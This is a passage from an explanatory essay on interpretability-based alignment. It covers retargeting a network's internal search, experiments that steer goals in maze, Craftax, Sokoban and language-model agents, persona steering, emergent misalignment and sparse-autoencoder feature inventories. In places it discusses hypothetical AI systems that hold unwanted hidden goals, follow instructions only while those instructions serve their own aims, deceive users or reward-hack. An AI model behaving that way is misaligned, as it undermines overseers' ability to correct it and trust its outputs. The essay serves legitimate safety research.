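with the lowest first, and stops when it reaches the cell that matches its goal coordinates.

From the centre of the grid, the robot can find a four-step route to (5, 5) after examining 5 cells. If we change the goal's coordinates to (1, 1) but leave the estimates alone, the robot first examines the cells near the old goal, which have a score of 4. The new goal has a score of 12, the highest on the grid, so the robot still finds a shortest route, but only after examining all 25 cells. On a 101 by 101 grid, it would examine 10,201 cells instead of 101.

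A robot that relied more heavily on the estimates would fail altogether. If it always stepped to the neighbouring cell with the lowest estimate, it would go to (5, 5), find that the coordinates didn't match, and move back and forth forever. To fix this, we would have to change 20 of the 25 estimates as well as the coordinates.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, raised this problem in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He thought an advanced system's heuristics would probably be much more specialized than those of today's A* programs, and he saw no clear way for engineers to adapt them to a new goal. He asked why training wouldn't fill a system with heuristics for its own goal if it only ever has one.

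Wentworth replied that systems can generate heuristics when they need them. One general method is to ignore some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier version. For example, ignoring a maze's walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is useful for solving the real maze. Our first planner's formula works this way, and it works for any goal because the robot recalculates it from the coordinates. Wentworth also thinks that heuristics depend mostly on the environment. For example, someone short of time should first look for a gap in the calendar, whether they want to buy groceries or go on vacation.

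Another commenter gave the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search relies on heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. If engineers gave it the goal of having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, those heuristics would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. The commenter expected retargeted systems to lose out to specialized ones. Others replied that a system as specialized as Stockfish wouldn't be generally intelligent, so it would pose less risk, and that a less efficient system with the right goal might be good enough if competition were limited.

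Much probably depends on how varied the training goals were. Stockfish's heuristics have only had to serve one goal. If a network had to achieve thousands of different goals, training would favour heuristics that help with most of them.

### Whether capable systems run such a search

Shah objects that the plan can't make use of partial interpretability. His more basic objection is that the AI systems people worry about probably won't contain a retargetable search. He considers the claim that they will a very specific one about how intelligence works, which researchers know little about, and he finds the arguments for it weak. Efficiency is another reason for doubt. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the work goes into coming up with those plans. If all of them serve the old goal, switching to a new goal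 can only lead the system to choose the least bad one.

Wentworth thought this objection treated search as producing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones. People usually plan by dealing with the tightest constraint first and breaking the problem into parts, and even A* doesn't generate lots of complete routes. People can evidently also plan for goals they have never had before. Wentworth gave the example of an acquaintance whose job had included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and moderating online debates.

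Shah doubted that engineers could easily retarget an adult human, even if they understood the brain's mechanisms and could edit them. Wentworth thought they could, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. He believed that most people rarely use their general search and rely mainly on stored solutions.

Wentworth and Shah also discussed which goal the engineers would change. If a wall with one gap crossed the grid, a planner might first set its target coordinates to the gap and then to the final destination. If the engineers made the coordinates always equal the new goal, the planner couldn't plan the detour. Wentworth therefore wanted to change only the "outermost call", the overall goal that produces the temporary ones. Shah accepted that a network could be organized like this, and that his point about efficiency didn't clearly apply if it was. But he still expected real systems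 to be more closely adapted to their training, with search in a minor role.

The plan doesn't strictly need training to produce the search. Programmers sometimes write the search themselves, as they did for the best Go and chess systems that Hubinger and colleagues discuss. Engineers would then know where it was.

It is harder to tell whether language models are more like our table or our planner. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains similar enough tasks. If that is right, language models are more like the table, and their performance should drop more than people's on rare tasks, such as a version of chess with slightly different rules. However, a planner whose heuristics suit only familiar tasks could also do poorly on rare ones. Success on tasks with no close match in the training data would count against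 the theory.

*LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) set off a debate about the related idea that models consist of a huge number of short, specialized circuits. One commenter suggested that training would produce such circuits because it adjusts every weight to improve performance on individual examples. Evolution instead keeps mutations that help over a whole lifetime, which favours general abilities. If so, the human ability to plan is weaker evidence about networks than Wentworth's example suggests.

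Another argument was that a long search is difficult because each token a model writes carries only about ten bits of information to the next step. Others replied that later steps can also use activations from earlier positions, and that simple circuits can work together to produce reasoning quite unlike what any of them does alone. A model might therefore use the text it writes to carry out a long search, even if no single component runs the whole search.

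This possibility has become more important with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In one sense these models are very easy to retarget, because users can give them a new task just by changing the prompt. But this doesn't solve the problem Wentworth had in mind, because a model with an unwanted goal of its own might follow instructions only as long as they served that goal. Shah has since said that getting better results from longer thinking is very different from having an explicit goal that engineers could replace. He seriously doubts that the first AI systems to transform society will have such a goal.

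### Whether the network has the right concept

Wentworth's first assumption depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different kinds of mind, including people and AI systems, come to use roughly the same concepts. His reason is that distant parts of the world affect one another mostly through a few summary quantities, while noise wipes out the details. This is much like Simon's second condition for near-decomposability, applied to the world. But an integrated network could represent a nearly decomposable world, so the network needn't be nearly decomposable too. It might use the right concept without having a component that engineers could connect to the search.

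*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) adds that the concept could exist but be very fuzzy. A network's concept of what the user wants might be clear for ordinary requests but vague for drastic plans that nobody has proposed. A powerful search could then find plans that fit the vague part of the concept but that no user would want. Wentworth guesses that user intentions are easier to express in a network's concepts than human values are, but he leaves the question to experiments.

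### Goals that no component represents

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Styles of Mental Representation*, criticized the assumption that a system can represent something only by having an explicit symbol or structure for it. Even if a chess player has a mental picture of the board, we still have to explain how the player uses that picture to choose a move. Eventually some mechanism has to respond in the right way without using another representation. Such a mechanism can follow the rule for how knights move even though the rule isn't written down anywhere in it.

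A goal can be tacit in the same way. A bacterium's many separate behaviours together spread its genes well, although nothing inside it represents that goal. Plants are similar. Hubinger and colleagues describe them as following heuristics that evolution selected. An engineer looking for a component that held the goal would find nothing to replace in a bacterium, a plant or our lookup table.

Wentworth answers that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. The grid example partly supports this. If we put a wall with a gap across the grid, a planner that searches whole routes can find a way around, while the table can leave its robot stuck against the wall. But bacteria can do a lot of damage without planning, and an AI system with enough learned responses could handle most of the situations it meets. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary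 or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

A network could also combine the two. Suppose it plans toward an explicit goal, but training has made it unlikely to consider any plan that would displease its evaluator. If engineers replaced the explicit goal, this tendency could remain.

### When the goal is spread through the network

If no component controls the goal, developers can still retrain the whole network. One commenter on Wentworth's post recommended this even for networks that have an internal search. If interpretability tools revealed the wrong goal, developers could restart training with different settings and check the new goal as soon as it became stable, without finishing the run. If the goal were tacit, they would have to rely more on testing the system's behaviour.

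Retraining may not change what the system does in situations outside the new training data. If we retrain the table robot to go to (1, 1), but only on routes within the bottom three rows, the ten entries in the top two rows keep their old values. The robot then passes every test in the bottom three rows but still goes to (5, 5) from the top two. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so its new behaviour may well extend beyond the retraining data, but developers can't assume that it extends everywhere.

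Engineers could also change one disposition at a time, such as a tendency to flatter users. Ward and colleagues did this when they removed reward hacking. This approach doesn't need a single point of control, but dispositions can interfere with one another. For example, if we change only the arrow at (3, 3) so that it points left, the robot moves to (2, 3), where the unchanged arrow sends it back.

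Abel and Ho show that combining good behaviours can also fail. In their example, a rat has one good route for collecting a big piece of cheese and a small blue one, and another for collecting the big piece and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes could take the rat straight to the big piece, missing both small ones. A rat with the combined goal of getting all three would plan a different route. By the same reasoning, giving a system many good dispositions might not make it pursue a good goal overall.

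Changing dispositions is also less reliable if the network contains a planner that the engineers have missed. Blocking one route to the old goal would stop a robot that followed a lookup table, but a planner could look for another route.

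## Experiments on locating and changing goals

Wentworth's plan works only if engineers can find the part of a network that sets its goal. Researchers have looked for such parts in several networks that steer toward a target. They have often redirected the networks' behaviour, but it is harder to say exactly what they changed.

Suppose a woman is driving to the airport and we want her to end up at the beach. We could make her want to go to the beach, convince her that the airport is at the beach, or grab the steering wheel at the next junction. The car turns the same way in all three cases, so we can distinguish them only by what happens later. If we grabbed the wheel, she turns back toward the airport as soon as she can. If we lied to her, she reaches the beach and starts looking for the terminal. If she wants to be at the beach, she stays there, and she would have found another road if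 the usual one had been closed.

An intervention on a network may change what it pursues, where it takes its target to be, or only its next action. Goal replacement requires changing what the network pursues. The source of the goal also matters, because the inner alignment problem is about goals that training has put in the weights, not tasks that a language model gets from its prompt.

### Moving the cheese in a maze

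*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million parameters that moves through mazes in search of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

The layout of the maze affects whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner. The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two fork. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which improved the predictions slightly even when the model also included the number of steps. The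 network apparently goes to the cheese more often when this distance is short, although a good planner would ignore it because the agent can't walk through walls.

Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels, and each position in a grid corresponds to a region of the maze. The researchers saw high activations wherever the cheese was in eleven of the channels. To check this, they ran the network on one maze while copying in the activations of those eleven channels from another. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Doing so changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else. So the channels mostly carry the location of the cheese, but also a little other information.

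The researchers then set a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 at that layer, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. To measure it, Mini and colleagues took the probability of each move on the direct route to a chosen square and calculated the geometric mean,

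$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where t is the number of moves and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability of making the right move aᵢ from square sᵢ. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are probabilities per move and not success rates. An agent that makes each of ten moves with a probability of 0.695 completes the route without a wrong move only 2.6% of the time, though it may still arrive after a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

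These edits changed the network's representation of where the cheese was, but not its pursuit of cheese. Another experiment supports this reading. The researchers ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. The network often behaved just as it did when the researchers hid the cheese, which suggests that the subtraction removed information about where the cheese was rather than the motivation to reach it. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, whereas a component that encoded the goal of reaching cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

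The goal of reaching the corner is harder to classify. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting the vector didn't make it less likely to. The researchers suspect that the vector raises the priority of reaching the corner. However, they calculated it by comparing a maze with an open path to the far top right to one without, so the vector may only indicate that such a path exists.

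Giving an agent a false belief about where its target is is a poor substitute for giving it a new goal. Engineers would have to keep supplying false locations, and a more capable system might detect that they were false. Even in this small network, the edited agent sometimes failed to go to the false cheese location, just as it sometimes fails to go to real cheese.

### Transplanting weights in a survival game

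*Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, describes an attempt to change what an agent pursues. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional Minecraft-like game. It has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools. The game rewards many achievements, so the researchers thought the agent might learn long-term planning that they could aim at different goals.

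They first looked for the agent's current goal in its activations. Their probes could predict its likely goals quite accurately, but so could probes given only the game state, because the situation usually makes the sensible next goal obvious. The activations therefore gave no sign of a goal beyond what was already in the input. Steering the agent with the directions from the probes didn't work either.

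The researchers had more success with the weights. They trained copies of the agent on different rewards, such as one only for killing cows, and penalized changes to the weights. Then they copied the weights that had changed the most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well at the new task as the retrained copy.

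This changes the agent's behavior over a whole game, not just its next action, but it doesn't show that the agent plans toward the new goal. The extra training may only have strengthened a reflex, such as attacking any cow in view. The post concludes that the agent has partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes" but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning, and that the results on the weights are inconclusive.

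The small number of changed weights is also weaker evidence of a stored goal than it seems, because the penalty encouraged the extra training to concentrate its changes in a few weights. And a system that doesn't plan at all may need only a few changes for a nearby goal, as the lookup table robot did.

Wentworth hoped for one component that engineers could aim at any target. In Craftax, different goals seemed to depend on different weights, and the researchers found those weights only by training on each goal. An engineer with a good training signal for a new goal could just use the retrained network. The agent had also already learned most of the new tasks in the ordinary game, and it is unclear how to extend the method to arbitrary goals. The post suggests that this may matter less for language models, which are trained on so much text that they may have learned about almost any goal an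 engineer would want.

### Changing plans in Sokoban

Evidence of planning is much stronger in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The most closely studied network, called a DRC, has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It learns by trial and error, with no built-in planning algorithm or model of how the game works.

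Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Together, the predictions look like a plan, parts of which grow forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. The plan gets more accurate when the network has extra time before it moves.

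The researchers changed the plan by adding directions learned by the probes to the activations at particular squares. They tested this on 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short route. The edit marked that route as unused and pointed the agent or the box toward the long one. A trial counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers added directions from probes with random weights.

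| Route and direction added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the trained probes did better on average at every layer. The edits changed the agent's whole route and not just its next action, although the researchers had to block the short route at every step. The agent's goal stayed the same, since a trial counted only if the agent put every box on a target.

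Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. They also tried to change which target the agent would go for next, the closest thing in the experiment to a choice of goal. This had an effect in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% in the best case. When the researchers imposed a bad plan and then stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

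*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced how the network makes its plans. Some of its channels each represent a direction of movement. High activation at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Small sets of weights, which the network applies at every square, extend a route step by step. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing it. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

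The researchers identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding the plan. When they stopped these channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the 59 reduced the share by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. The function is well localized by the standards of most interpretability research. The researchers also understood it well enough to extend it. When they multiplied the weights that lengthen routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

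They also tried to make the agent take a different move by editing various groups of channels. Editing the planned routes of boxes worked 86.3% of the time. Editing the channels that pass the next move to the output worked 99.7% of the time, but those channels hold only the next move. The most effective edit reveals the least about the agent's goal, so success rates like these don't show whether researchers have found a goal.

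### Whether the Sokoban network has a goal to replace

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer that arises through training. They say this settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. In their earlier paper, they had concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value, because they had found no representation of a plan's value. In the later paper, they propose that the activations along a route serve as something like the route's value.

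That seems plausible, because the network builds competing routes and the stronger one wins. But part of what it optimizes is tacit. The agent receives a small penalty for each move in training, so it should favor short routes, and it generally does. Yet the activations along a route don't represent its length. Short routes win because the network finishes them first. If a route grows by one square at each end every time the layers run, a route of 8 squares is complete after 4 runs and one of 12 squares after 6, by which time the shorter one may already have suppressed it. An engineer who wanted to remove the agent's preference for short routes would find no stored preference to delete. However, the researchers made the agent take the longer of two routes by exploiting this mechanism, so a tacit preference isn't necessarily beyond an engineer's control.

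The goal of filling the targets is more explicit, because the backward half of each plan starts at the target squares. An engineer might be able to make it start at another kind of square, which would be much closer to what Wentworth had in mind. The interventions in these three papers changed routes and moves, and *Searching for Goals* describes retargeting as infeasible in this environment. Researchers can therefore change the plans of the network that provides the best evidence of a learned planner, but they have not replaced its goal.

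### A language model with a goal in its prompt

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a grid drawn in text and told it to reach a square marked G in as few steps as possible. The goal was in the input, but the weights could still influence how the model pursued it.

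The model showed signs of an attraction to keys that did not come from the goal in its prompt. When the researchers added a key that had no use, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, replacing the goal in the prompt would not remove this attraction.

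The activations contained a rough map of the grid. A small neural network probe identified the contents of about 70% of the squares, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe was 39.1% accurate, compared with 75.7% for the neural network, so the map doesn't correspond to a few simple directions.

The decoded map helps distinguish a wrong belief about the grid from a failure to pursue the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures come from the model's inaccurate picture of the grid. The figure probably overstates the effect. Two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so some mistakes would be optimal by chance even on a randomly wrong map.

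The researchers could also decode short plans. From activations recorded just before the model began to reason, a decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time and the first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing all five. From activations recorded after the reasoning, it predicted the first move 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. Accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75% to 60%. Reasoning seems to make the activations carry more information about the next move and less about the wider layout.

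In a preliminary experiment, the researchers intervened on the activations by copying them from one run into another. The two runs used small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and called for different moves. Copying a single layer's activations at the grid text, or just before or after the reasoning, didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once at the grid text or just before the answer did change it.

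Copying the activations from every layer at the grid text is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. It changes the model's representation of its own position or the target's, but not the instruction to reach the target. Copying them just before the answer may change only the next action. Neither result identifies a component that holds the goal.

The researchers could use probes to read the map and parts of the plan from a single layer, but replacing activations at that layer had no effect. The model may hold the same information in many places, so that the others make up for a change in one. Or it may not use the information at the places where the probes found it. Either way, engineers have little reason to think they can replace a goal at a given spot just because a probe reads it accurately there.

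### Steering character traits

A language model's general character depends less on any one prompt, so it may be a better place to look for something like a goal in the weights. Researchers often study it by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs or removing one. Barez and colleagues list steering among the safety applications of interpretability. If h is an activation vector, v a direction and α the strength, adding the direction gives

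$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Subtracting the cheese vector was an example of this, with α = −1. To remove the direction entirely, researchers subtract the part of the activation that lies along it, much as Ronchetti's projection does. As with ROME's edits, side effects arise when other abilities use an overlapping direction. For example, if the directions for flattery and tact overlap, a model that stops flattering people may also become less tactful.

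*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) studies traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up. To find a direction for a trait, the researchers compared a model's average activations when it was instructed to show the trait and when it was instructed to avoid it. When further training gave a model one of these traits, steering against the direction afterwards reduced the trait but could also lower general ability. Adding the direction during that training worked better and preserved more of the model's ability, apparently because the steering already supplied the trait, so the model learned less of it.

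Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues used a direction from one such model to suppress misaligned answers in models trained on different data. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a "toxic persona" feature strongly controlled the effect, and that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. This is convenient for developers, but it also suggests that training can easily change such traits, possibly in both directions. Steering a running model doesn't change its weights, so the trait can return as soon as the steering stops.

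These directions have a much wider influence than a channel that holds the next move in Sokoban, since one direction can affect a model's answers on many unrelated subjects. But a direction can have wide influence without storing a goal, just as alcohol makes many people more talkative in all sorts of situations without containing their goals. A direction for malice might change the model's tone, its choice of which character to play, or how readily it refuses, without containing anything that the model plans toward.

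Asking a steered model for its opinions can't show that the direction is a single point of control, because it doesn't test whether the model would plan for a new goal. The Craftax experiment came closer, since the transplanted weights changed what the agent achieved over whole games. But each goal needed a new round of training, and the experiment found no sign of long-term planning.

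## Listing and checking every feature

Researchers can remove a hazardous fact or replace a goal only if they know what to look for. A complete inventory of a network's features would also include dangerous ones that nobody had thought of. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) proposed such an inventory as a step towards showing that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Researchers call this plan enumerative safety.

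Chris Olah returned to the idea in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He writes that machine learning normally deals with average performance on familiar data, but a claim like "a model will never lie" is about the worst case on unfamiliar data. Nobody can test every input. Testing every state of the network is also impossible, because 100 on-or-off features have about 10³⁰ combinations. But if researchers can reason about each feature independently, they have only 100 things to check. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and says the research direction may well not work.

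A safe model can have features that represent harmful things. A model that helps a bank spot fraud, for instance, needs some representation of fraud. Elhage and colleagues therefore hope to show something subtler than the absence of such features, for example that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits.

The argument for the plan has four premises:

1. Every property of the network that matters to safety is an explicit feature.
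2. The inventory contains all of these features.
3. Researchers can judge each feature by itself.
4. Features that are safe separately are also safe together.

### Superposition

Researchers can't list and check a language model's features simply by going through its neurons, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

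Their toy model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers h and then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Each column of W is one feature's direction, b is a set of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose there are five features, each either 0 or 1, and h has only two numbers. We can space the five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and choose their lengths so that an active feature adds 1.45 to its own output, 0.45 to the outputs of its two neighbours and −1.17 to the other two. Setting every constant in b to −0.45 then gives these results:

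| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output reproduces any single active feature perfectly, so two numbers can represent five features when only one is active at a time. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, the output shows neither of them and instead shows some of feature 2, which isn't active.

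How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of five features is independently active 1% of the time, two or more are active on about 0.1% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small networks to compress 20 features into five numbers. The networks represented only the five most important features when all the features were often active, and represented more as the features became rarer.

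Many features of language are extremely rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people as obscure as some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens. Reserving a neuron for each such feature would be wasteful. Still, Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even in a network that has enough neurons for every feature.

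### How a sparse autoencoder makes the list

If superposition is right, the features are directions, and researchers have to find them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activations h from one place in the network and computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here z has one number for each entry in the dictionary, and each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one entry. Training lowers the loss

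$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity so that only a few entries are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers normally fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every z and lengthening every direction to compensate. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active entries. After training, people or other AI models label each entry by looking at the texts that activate it.

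The dictionary's training loss doesn't measure danger or what the network does with its activations. An entry is useful in training only if it improves reconstruction on average, which puts rare features at a disadvantage. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and accounts for 10% of the variation in the activations there. Omitting it from the dictionary would leave only about one part in 10 million more of the total variation unexplained.

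### Whether every danger is a feature

Researchers have found many directions that track recognizable properties, and changing some of them changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. This is good evidence that networks represent some things as directions. But enumerative safety needs the strong feature hypothesis, which is that interpretable features account for everything the network computes. Finding more features doesn't establish this, because the network could also compute things that no interpretable feature accounts for.

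A list of every feature in a network could still omit the reason for a decision. Suppose a chess program examines thousands of positions and then prefers one move to another. Some component must hold the chosen move, and others may hold scores for particular positions. But the reason for the choice is the search as a whole, and perhaps no component represents it. If a model misled a user after a similar calculation, an inspector might find features for the user and the false statement but none for the motive. The same problem arises with bacteria and lookup tables, which have tacit goals but don't search.

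Identifying a feature can also leave most of how it works unexplained. For example, a network with a feature for Arabic might recognize the language by its alphabet alone or by its grammar as well. These two mechanisms would fail on different inputs.

Models can recall facts for which nobody has found a feature. A model might do this through the combined effect of many weights, without any direction that represents the fact. Supporters of larger dictionaries sometimes infer instead that many features remain undiscovered. That may be true, but the inference assumes that a model needs a separate feature for each fact it recalls.

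Some features don't fit on a single direction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites earlier work that found circular representations in language models, such as one for the days of the week. A position on a circle takes two coordinates, and neither identifies the day alone. A dictionary can cover the circle with several entries, but the boundaries between them are partly arbitrary.

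### What the dictionaries leave unexplained

Engels and colleagues examined published dictionaries for three open models with 2, 8 and 9 billion parameters. They divided each activation x into three parts:

$$x = \text{SAE}(x) + Bx + r(x)$$

SAE(x) is the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation x. Bx is the part of the reconstruction error that a linear formula can predict from x, and r(x) is the rest of the error.

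The linear part made up between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary. It shrank as dictionaries grew, which makes sense if it contains features that larger dictionaries learn. But in the middle layers, r(x) stayed roughly the same size even with dictionaries many times larger, as long as about the same number of entries were active. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

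When reconstructions were inserted into the running models, r(x) hurt the predictions about as much as its size would suggest. New autoencoders were also trained on each part of the error. The one for r(x) had a higher reconstruction error and entries that were harder to interpret, so r(x) probably contains fewer undiscovered features. A better procedure for choosing which entries to activate reduced r(x) only slightly.

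If the pattern continues, adding entries won't make the inventory complete. But Engels and colleagues found that the dictionaries of earlier layers could account for more of the unexplained part, so other methods may do better. The evidence covers only sparse autoencoders as researchers trained them in 2024, and it doesn't prove that the unexplained part can't be interpreted.

### Dictionaries that disagree

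A complete list of features should be the same each time someone makes it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They matched each entry in one autoencoder's dictionary with an entry in the other's and counted the two as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated). Only 30% of entries were shared in dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 42% in dictionaries of about 33,000 entries for a much smaller model. The shared fraction generally fell as the dictionaries grew.

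Perhaps each run finds a random sample of one fixed stock of features, in which case researchers could pool the results of several runs. We can test this with the nine dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained for the smaller model. If each of the other eight had a 42% chance of containing any given entry, the share of entries found in none of them would be

$$0.58^8 \approx 0.013$$

The actual share was about 35%. Some entries turn up in nearly every dictionary and many hardly ever do, so the entries are not drawn with equal probability from a fixed stock. The unshared entries are not all junk, since one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

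Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026). They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries each on GPT-2. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Deleting stable entries harmed reconstructions and predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries mostly represented surface details of the text, such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

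The individual unstable entries didn't recur across runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from dividing the same space in different ways. They could also build a new dictionary mostly out of stable entries without making its reconstructions noticeably worse.

This answers part of the worry, because runs can disagree without finding different facts about the network. But GPT-2 is small, and Paulo and Belrose found less agreement with larger dictionaries. The measurements of harm are also averages, so a rare and dangerous entry could look unimportant. Agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the list is complete, since every run could miss the same thing. If the grid is arbitrary, the inspector still has to choose which one to inspect. *Diminishing Returns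 of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

### Entries that merge and entries with gaps

Researchers also choose how long the list is. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. Some entries made the reconstructions worse, because the smaller dictionary already had something similar and the shared information was now counted twice. Others made the reconstructions better, which showed that the smaller dictionary had been missing some information entirely.

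Large dictionaries have a different fault, so the largest dictionary is not necessarily the best. Leask and colleagues illustrate this fault with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. The true list has six features, but a dictionary with room for nine entries may instead list every combination, such as "blue square" and "red circle".

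The sparsity penalty favours combined entries such as "blue square" over separate entries for blue and square. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and a blue square activates each with a strength of 1, the penalty for using separate entries is 2λ. A single "blue square" entry, pointing halfway between the two directions, gives the same perfect reconstruction with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, a list of combinations could have 1,000 entries instead of 30.

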